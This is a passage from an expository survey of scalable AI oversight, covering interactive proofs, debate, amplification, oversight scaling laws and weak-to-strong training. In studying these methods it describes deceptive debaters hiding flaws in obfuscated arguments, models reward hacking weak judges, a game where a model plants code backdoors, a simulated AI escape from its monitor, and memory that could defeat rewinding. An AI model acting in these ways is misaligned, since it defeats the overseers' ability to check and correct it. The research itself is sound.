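Adi Shamir extended these methods to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One such problem is whether White can force a win within a given number of moves in chess generalized to boards of any size. No short list of variations settles this, but a prover who knows the answer can convince a verifier who could never work it out alone. The theorem also limits interactive proofs with one prover to problems in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could calculate the best possible prover's chance of success.

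The honest prover in these protocols may need exponential time, which no real system has. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed "interactive proofs for muggles", a protocol for delegating ordinary computations. It treats a computation as a circuit with many layers of simple operations. The prover claims a value for the output, and sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below. The prover and verifier repeat this step until they reach the input, which the verifier can check directly.

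Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) state in *How to Avoid Debate* that the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only slightly with the total number of operations. Such a protocol suits computations with a huge number of operations in few layers, such as a single pass through a neural network. A customer could use it to check that a company had run the model it promised, but not that the model's answer was true or harmless.

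Blockchains use a related kind of short proof that needs no conversation. It is sound only if the prover can't break certain cryptography, which is a worrying assumption when the prover may be better at cryptography than the verifier. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether overseers of AI should rely on this assumption. They cite AI-discovered disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under review when they wrote, and a faster attack on the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those disproofs being correct.

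Urmila Mahadev's 2018 protocol for checking quantum computers also depends on cryptography. An ordinary computer probably can't redo a large quantum computation in a reasonable time, but Mahadev showed that it can check the result, and that an honest prover needs only a quantum computer. The quantum computer first commits to a quantum state that encodes a record of its computation. The verifier then either tests this commitment or requests measurements of the state and decodes the results with a secret key. Without the key, the quantum computer can't tell which measurement the verifier has chosen, so it can't tailor a fake state to it. The guarantee assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors, whose difficulty many newer encryption schemes also rely on.

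Interactive proofs can also help someone check what a machine has learned from data. A verifier can estimate a classifier's error rate from a modest number of labelled examples, but it is harder to check that no other classifier of the same type would do much better. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff showed that for one type of classifier, a verifier with a prover's help can check this with far fewer examples than it would take to learn the classifier. For another type, the verifier needs as many examples as learning does, however long it interacts with the prover.

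### Proofs that nobody foresaw

Mathematicians already accept results from systems whose reasoning they couldn't have predicted. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, but a small program called the kernel accepts it only if a fixed set of rules permits every step. A correct kernel will therefore reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, even if it came from a mistake or a trick in the much larger system that produced it. This check needs no random questions because the proof is itself a certificate, though it may be millions of lines long.

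One example is the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are many-dimensional relatives of the cube. A cube has three dimensions and six flat sides, and any corner can be reached from any other in at most three steps along its edges. Hirsch asked whether a polytope with d dimensions and n sides ever needs more than n − d steps. In 2010, Francisco Santos found one that does. The polynomial version would have limited the number of steps to some polynomial in d and n (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

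According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some experts had expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true and others false, but most wouldn't have bet either way. Huiberts, who works on such problems, believed the result without looking at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could have inspected a counterexample directly. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest one in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits.

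Readers have less evidence that a proof is correct when it has no such certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results, repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone defined "polytope" so strictly that nothing qualified, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all polytopes. If the definition were too loose, a supposed counterexample might not be a polytope.

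Even a correct formal statement may not answer the question people care about. Many were interested in the Hirsch conjecture because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning and scheduling problems, which in theory moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof rules out a polynomial limit on the number of steps for any version that visits only exact corners. But practical versions first make small changes to the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that certain methods that do this run in polynomial time. The disproof is therefore correct but doesn't imply that the simplex method is slow in practice.

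### Checking work that depends on human judgement

Overseers of AI often need to check work that has no complete mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which a human expert must judge whether each passage is correct. They treat the expert as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't see.

Sum-check doesn't work with such an oracle because the verifier must be able to evaluate g at a random point, as *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) explains. In the small example, g had a value at x = 10 even though the original sum used only 0 and 1. An expert can judge the passages that exist, but the other points have no passages to judge. Debate between two AI models can handle oracles, but it needs one of the models to be truthful and both to be equally able.

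Chen and colleagues use a single prover, which may be dishonest, and assume that the task is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the expert's answers wouldn't change the result. Suppose an AI system's conclusion depends on a million expert judgements and would stay the same if up to 5 per cent of them changed. The system first commits to a full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change. It then gives a short proof that these answers lead to its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, more than 5 per cent of the answers must be wrong too. The verifier puts a random sample of the questions to a real expert. With a sample of 270, the chance of missing every wrong answer is less than one in a million.

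This version is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against provers with unlimited computing power, but those require more work from the verifier.

Some such assumption is necessary, because no efficient protocol can work for every task that uses an oracle. If a contract has 10,000 clauses and a single bad one makes it unacceptable, an expert who reads 100 clauses chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless experts, but it wouldn't make the contract task robust, because answers about the bad clause would still be one in 10,000 of the total, however many people judged each clause.

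The other protocol drops the robustness assumption and requires the verifier to ask the oracle only one question, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of fairly low degree. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial. However, calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally requires reading the whole database, so the verifier would need someone trustworthy to do the calculation.

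### Rewinding the prover

An overseer who runs an AI model on its own computers can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. The model then answers each question without knowing about the others. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the cryptographic fingerprint, which normally commits a prover to its answers so that it can't adjust later ones to fit earlier ones. A model restored to its saved state can't make such adjustments, so the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

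The protocol still assumes a robust task and a model with no memory that survives the rewinding. A model that could save a note on another computer, or send a message to another copy of itself, could break the guarantee. The verifier has to read a full description of the computation once, but can reuse that preparation for new inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a weak classifier that saw only six pixels of a picture at a time and was right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation took the majority of the classifier's votes on up to 67 million random six-pixel views. The verifier had to consult the classifier only about 76 times to have less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. In the largest test, the verifier took about an eighth as long as doing the computation directly, while the prover took about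 60 times as long.

The protocol added less in this case than these savings suggest. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without a prover. They also chose pictures for which the majority was clear. The experiment didn't test computations that process the votes further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, for which the protocol would be more useful.

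### When the verifier is a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a person question a language model about a claim and allows for the person's mistakes in checking. The person rejects the claim if a check fails. Each passed check adds evidence. The amount depends on how likely the check is to expose a false claim and how likely the person is to carry it out correctly. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold. If these probabilities are right, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model does.

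One of their examples is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser checks requirements at random and gets each check right 90 per cent of the time. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 0.9 per cent chance of exposing it. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent, the organiser would have to require the schedule to pass 332 checks. Any of those checks could wrongly fail a good schedule, so the protocol gives almost no guarantee that a good schedule will be accepted. Checking all 100 requirements twice would be better.

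Random checks work much better when any error is likely to show up. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The person picks a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would keep the risk of accepting a wrong answer below 3.3 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent if the person put the same effort into multiplying the tables directly. But they assumed rather than measured how reliable people would be at each task.

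In simulations, one language model questioned another without following the protocol's rules for choosing checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign of a good answer. Questioning the prover makes a weak verifier reliable only if the questions have a known chance of exposing an error.

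### The need for a specification

The verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocols is too weak to carry out the computation, but it has a description of it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could work without a description, which would cover tasks that people don't know how to do themselves. Guan and colleagues' verifier also needs a description. In one of their examples, an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. To use the protocol, someone would first have to write a procedure that determines which questions to put to a legal expert and how to combine the answers. If that procedure left out a relevant law, an honest prover could give a valid proof of the wrong conclusion.

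Zhang and colleagues' protocol requires that the claim be definitely true or false, and that the person using it have checks that can expose a false one. It doesn't need a procedure for finding the answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements. A person could use the protocol to confirm that a business plan's figures add up and that no two deadlines conflict, but not that the plan is good.

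## Splitting a judgement too hard for the overseer: debate and amplification

Nobody can write a procedure that decides whether a business plan is good, but people can answer many narrow questions about one, such as whether its rent estimate is realistic. Debate and amplification, both proposed in 2018, are meant to build hard judgements out of easy ones like these. In debate, two AI models argue about an answer until their dispute narrows to a point that a person can check. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers.

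### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two equally capable models, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the other's last point, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the judge can settle, without the judge ever seeing a complete list of arguments for each place.

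The same narrowing works for counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points out a wrong half, Alice splits that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice could have won only by giving the true total. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, this takes 300 rounds, even though there are too many numbers for anyone to check them all.

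Irving and Christiano's team proved that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, as can interactive proofs with one prover. Alone, the judge can solve problems in P. If one debater can show it a solution, it can settle problems in NP. If a second debater can reply, it can settle claims of the form "Alice can make a statement that no reply by Bob defeats". Longer debates settle claims with more alternations, in which Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such claims cover every problem in PSPACE. The judge evaluates only the finished debate, much as a novice can see who won a game of Go without being able to judge the moves.

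The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can settle efficiently, the number of places the judge must check in the transcript grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power. Real debaters also have to be closely matched, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can match them by having one model play both sides. Even then, Irving and colleagues worry that people may keep believing what they already believe, whatever the debaters say.

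In their first experiment, the judge had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels, like the weak classifier in Guan and colleagues' later test. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, it sided with the honest one in 88.9 per cent of debates, or 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start and stick to it.

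### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests on physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. Changes to the rules fixed several problems, but the obfuscated-argument problem remained. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could locate.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which.

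Suppose Alice divides the disputed range into ten parts in each of three rounds, so that her full argument consists of 1,000 small claims. All of them are plausible, but exactly one is false. If Bob can only guess which range to challenge, he reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,000, and Alice wins the other 999 with a wrong answer. Developers training on these debates would need about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance that Bob catches Alice at least once.

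The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One of Barnes and Christiano's arguments used about 30 claims to cover less than half of the case. On the most detailed claims, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96 per cent likely to be true, a difference that few judges could settle.

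Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks would do this if the argument is not too long, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions lack such arguments. For example, an expert may be right because of long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

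Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier job. This debater, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, but only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The first debater, the prover, has to show that these estimates are wrong:

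1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is larger the more the estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the main claim. If this differs from the first estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
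4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can determine that one of the 1,000 small claims is false but not which one. It can assign each claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true while ruling out that all of them are true. If the prover always bets that 99.9 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 of a point on each of the 999 true claims and loses 99.9 points on the false one, so its average gain is zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has more information than the estimator about where the flaw is.

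The estimator therefore only has to produce probabilities that this particular prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. It doesn't have to determine which subclaims are true or predict what the prover will do next. This requirement is a version of outcome indistinguishability, a standard that Dwork and colleagues introduced for forecasts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, provided that the prover splits each claim into few parts. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, but nobody has those in practice, so developers would have to hope that training produces one. The human overseer can be far weaker than both models.

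This protection makes the honest prover's job harder. Suppose an argument has ten true subclaims and fails if any one of them is false. A dishonest estimator could claim that exactly one is false without saying which. Each of its estimates would be off by only ten percentage points, yet together they would imply that the whole argument fails.

To prevent this, the protocol needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. By contrast, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Critical flaws would have to affect a quarter of those studies to overturn the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4.

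Stability also reduces the training needed. With simple recursive debate, developers may need about qᵈ debates to see one useful result, where d is the number of rounds. The new protocol requires a number proportional to ρᵈ. With q = 10 subclaims, three rounds and a ρ of 2, the number of debates would fall from about 1,000 to about 8, ignoring constant factors.

If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when it is right. The protocol is therefore safe but sometimes useless, particularly for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. They assume that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it uses, and that the final human judgements are right. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined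 stability, and three of the co-authors later corrected it.

### Amplification and what the overseer must know

Amplification keeps the overseer more capable than the system being overseen by letting the overseer use copies of that system. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of this improved model help the person with the next set of questions.

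Suppose the first model works as well as a person who spends an hour on each question, and the overseer is a person who always asks ten subquestions, each to a separate copy of the model. The person and the ten copies do about 11 hours of work. If the next model learns to match that, the person and ten copies of it do about 111 hours of work, and after another round about 1,111. At every stage the overseer is a person with ten copies of the model, so it should be more capable than one copy. This assumes that each model learns to match its overseer and that people can split the questions usefully.

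Irving and colleagues show that amplification, like debate, can in theory solve any problem in PSPACE. In debate, the opponent looks for the important subquestion, but in basic amplification the person has to think of it. A debate about which of 1,000 holiday destinations is best needs only two statements, because one debater names a place and the other can name a better one if it exists. Amplification that compares two places at a time needs about ten levels of subquestions.

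Christiano requires the overseer to know whatever the overseen system knows, a condition he calls universality. Being more capable overall isn't enough. Suppose a model recommends a cheap way of making a chemical and knows that the process will poison a river. The overseer must be able to find out about the poisoning, but doesn't have to predict the recommendation. Barnes and Christiano explain that an overseer with this knowledge could foresee the harm and train the model not to make such plans.

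Adding copies doesn't guarantee this. A model may have learned a pattern from its training data that it can't justify in steps, and there may be no set of subquestions that reveals it. Barnes and Christiano also expect obfuscated arguments to limit amplification, since a person can split a question into parts that look answerable but aren't.

People can also be poor at judging isolated steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

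### Experiments with weaker judges

Recent experiments have used short debates, with at most about three statements from each side. They test whether an opposing argument helps a weaker judge, but not whether debaters can narrow down a huge argument over many rounds.

Debate made people's judgements more accurate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Non-experts chose which of two statements about a little-known development in science or technology was true, both before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question. About half the judges were set up to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change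 that chance could easily explain.

An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not far above guessing. Weighted votes by groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point instead of the one debated. Those judges' accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but chance could easily produce an increase of that size.

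Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall may have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve group accuracy.

Debate may be more valuable in training. A model trained on a weaker judge's approval tends to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67 per cent of the problems by itself.

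When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to argue against each solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that as training continued. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without debate. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

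These benefits depended on strict limits on the critic. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the debaters exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a parallel study by Wells and others in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

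A critic seems to help a weaker judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In the three pairs where both conditions held, adding a critic made the judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, and the critic didn't help. Developers could test for both conditions in advance, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

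The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that letting the model answer its critic made no difference with their normal judge, but it did help when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before deciding.

Experiments from 2024 left it unclear whether debate worked. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A study led by Kenton found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains when the text was hidden from the judge came from debaters quoting useful passages, not from better checking.

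### Rating overseers and chaining them together

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change as the capability gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to defeat it, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

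1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50 per cent chance. A guard 400 points behind has a 1/11 chance, or about 9 per cent, and one 400 points ahead has a 91 per cent chance.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and his co-authors used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill at a game follows three straight lines. It is flat while models are too weak to play, rises with general ability g once g passes a threshold g₁, and is flat again above a second threshold g₂, where more ability no longer helps. On the rising part,

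game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the rating of players below the first threshold and α is the number of game points that each point of general ability adds. A simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern. They then tested four oversight games:

- Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them
- Debate, in which a judge chooses between two debaters with opposite answers
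- Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program
- Wargames, in which one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the result

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, although those faults were no harder to detect.

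A weak overseer might also oversee a much stronger system through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each link. Suppose each point of general ability adds one game point for both sides, and overseers have an 800-point advantage over systems of equal general ability. An overseer facing a system 1,200 general points stronger is then 400 game points behind and has a 9 per cent chance of success. With three equal links, each overseer is 400 game points ahead, so the whole chain has a chance of (10/11)³, or 75 per cent.

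This works only because the game gives guards an 800-point advantage. Without it, direct oversight would succeed about once in 1,001 attempts and the three-link chain once in 1,331.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the chance of overseeing a system 400 general points above the first guard, with the best number of links for each game. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames, and they fall further for stronger systems. Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random guards in the other games almost never win. The estimates also extend the lines beyond the data, since the weakest and strongest models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, are only 274 points apart.

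Game scores can show which side gains more from extra ability under particular rules, which helps people design oversight that favours the overseer. But they can't measure how likely a real system is to defeat its overseers. The opponents in these games acted against the guards because they were prompted to. People could often spot the faults in Backdoor Code immediately, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out.

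The success rate for one game also understates the risk over many games. If oversight works 99 per cent of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 69 games. The calculation for chains also treats the links as independent, but real links may affect one another, especially if each model learned from the one before it and picked up the same blind spots.

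## Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the overseer's judgements. An overseer can also train a stronger system on its existing judgements, mistakes included, in the hope that the system learns the task but not the mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The overseer labels the examples it can and doesn't have to predict what the trained system will do.

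Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They used a small model in place of the human overseer, on tasks with known answers, so that they could measure the result:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels. This is the strong student.
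3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO, a much stronger model. AlexNet classified 54.90 per cent of test images correctly, the student 66.83 per cent, and a DINO model trained on correct labels 74.49 per cent. The student therefore closed 11.93 points of the 19.59-point gap between AlexNet and the DINO model trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 61 per cent.

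A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. A high PGR can still reflect a small improvement. In one of Jeon and colleagues' tests on shop reviews, a student beat its supervisor by only 0.9 percentage points but had a PGR of 53 per cent, because the whole gap was 1.7 points.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues hoped that a student trained on its supervisor's labels could avoid reproducing the supervisor's errors, because large models learn a great deal in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to indicate which task the model should do, rather than teach it the task.

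They used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered only about 25 per cent. The researchers raised this to nearly 80 per cent by adding a confidence loss to the training objective. This loss rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. It did slightly worse than plain training when the capability gap was small.

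On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered less. Using a chain of intermediate models, each training the next, helped in chess but only a little on the language tasks.

The worst results were in reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. This result matters more than the others because an overseer would most naturally use the method to train a reward model on human judgements.

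The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to match the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones.

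### Why a student can surpass its supervisor

A student can correct errors that conflict with what it has already learned. Suppose a supervisor values two identical flats, each worth £500,000, at £600,000 and £800,000. The student has learned to treat identical flats alike, so it must give both the same value. The value that best fits the supervisor's labels is £700,000.

In units of £100,000, the supervisor's errors are 1 and 3, so its average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student is wrong by 2 on both flats, so its average squared error is 4. The student and supervisor differ by 1 on each flat, so their average squared disagreement is 1. The student's average squared error equals the supervisor's minus this disagreement (5 − 1 = 4).

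Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

They call the disagreement the misfit. The theorem has three conditions. The student must find the function that fits the labels most closely among all those it can learn. These functions must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set must also include the correct function. The set is convex if developers freeze most of a network and train only its last, linear layer.

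The proof is geometric. The student is the point in a convex set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

Real models meet these conditions only approximately, which adds error terms to the bound. Charikar and colleagues tested the bound by training models to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight supervisors of different sizes. The students' actual errors were 3 to 19 per cent higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, but this formula could still be used to identify the best of the eight students.

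Later work relaxes the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and weaken the convexity condition, but with an extra error term. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound on average error that doesn't require convexity, but this bound also has an extra term.

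The theorem does not guarantee any gain for a student flexible enough to match every label, because its misfit is zero. Limits on the student are therefore useful, and one such limit is the amount of data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained in the same way. The student can still outperform the teacher, but only if it has enough labels to learn the task and not so many that it also learns the teacher's errors. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and others, in which adding more labels from a teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

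### What pretraining contributes

Two papers from 2026 support the idea that weak labels draw out something the student has already partly learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 saved copies of one language model and 317 of another, from different stages of pretraining. They trained each copy on a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from early in pretraining did worse than their supervisor. Later students did better than it, and then the improvement levelled off.

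Their mathematical model behaves similarly. A student with random initial weights can't beat its supervisor, even if it trains on correct answers, because the task is too hard to learn from the available data. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the right solution that imperfect labels can move it closer. The student still stops improving at some distance from the solution, and one term in their bound on the squared distance grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic error.

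Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simple student network that has to find one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining has already narrowed the search to a much smaller space of s dimensions, and the supervisor's labels help the student find the direction within it. The student needs roughly s^1.5 examples, whereas a learner without pretraining needs at least about d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, this is about 1,000 examples instead of at least 10,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. But the supervisor's errors limit the guaranteed accuracy, so the theorem better explains why the student learns from few examples than why it would outperform its supervisor.

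The example of the two flats shows why this limit exists. The student removed the part of the supervisor's error that differed between the flats. It kept the £200,000 by which the supervisor overvalued them on average, because nothing in its information about the flats contradicted that amount.

Developers might try to remove errors from the weak supervisor's labels by having the strong model rewrite them before training, a method called label refinement. The strong model sees some of the supervisor's examples, infers what they are meant to show, and writes new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in their model of the problem, both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave an error that more data doesn't remove.

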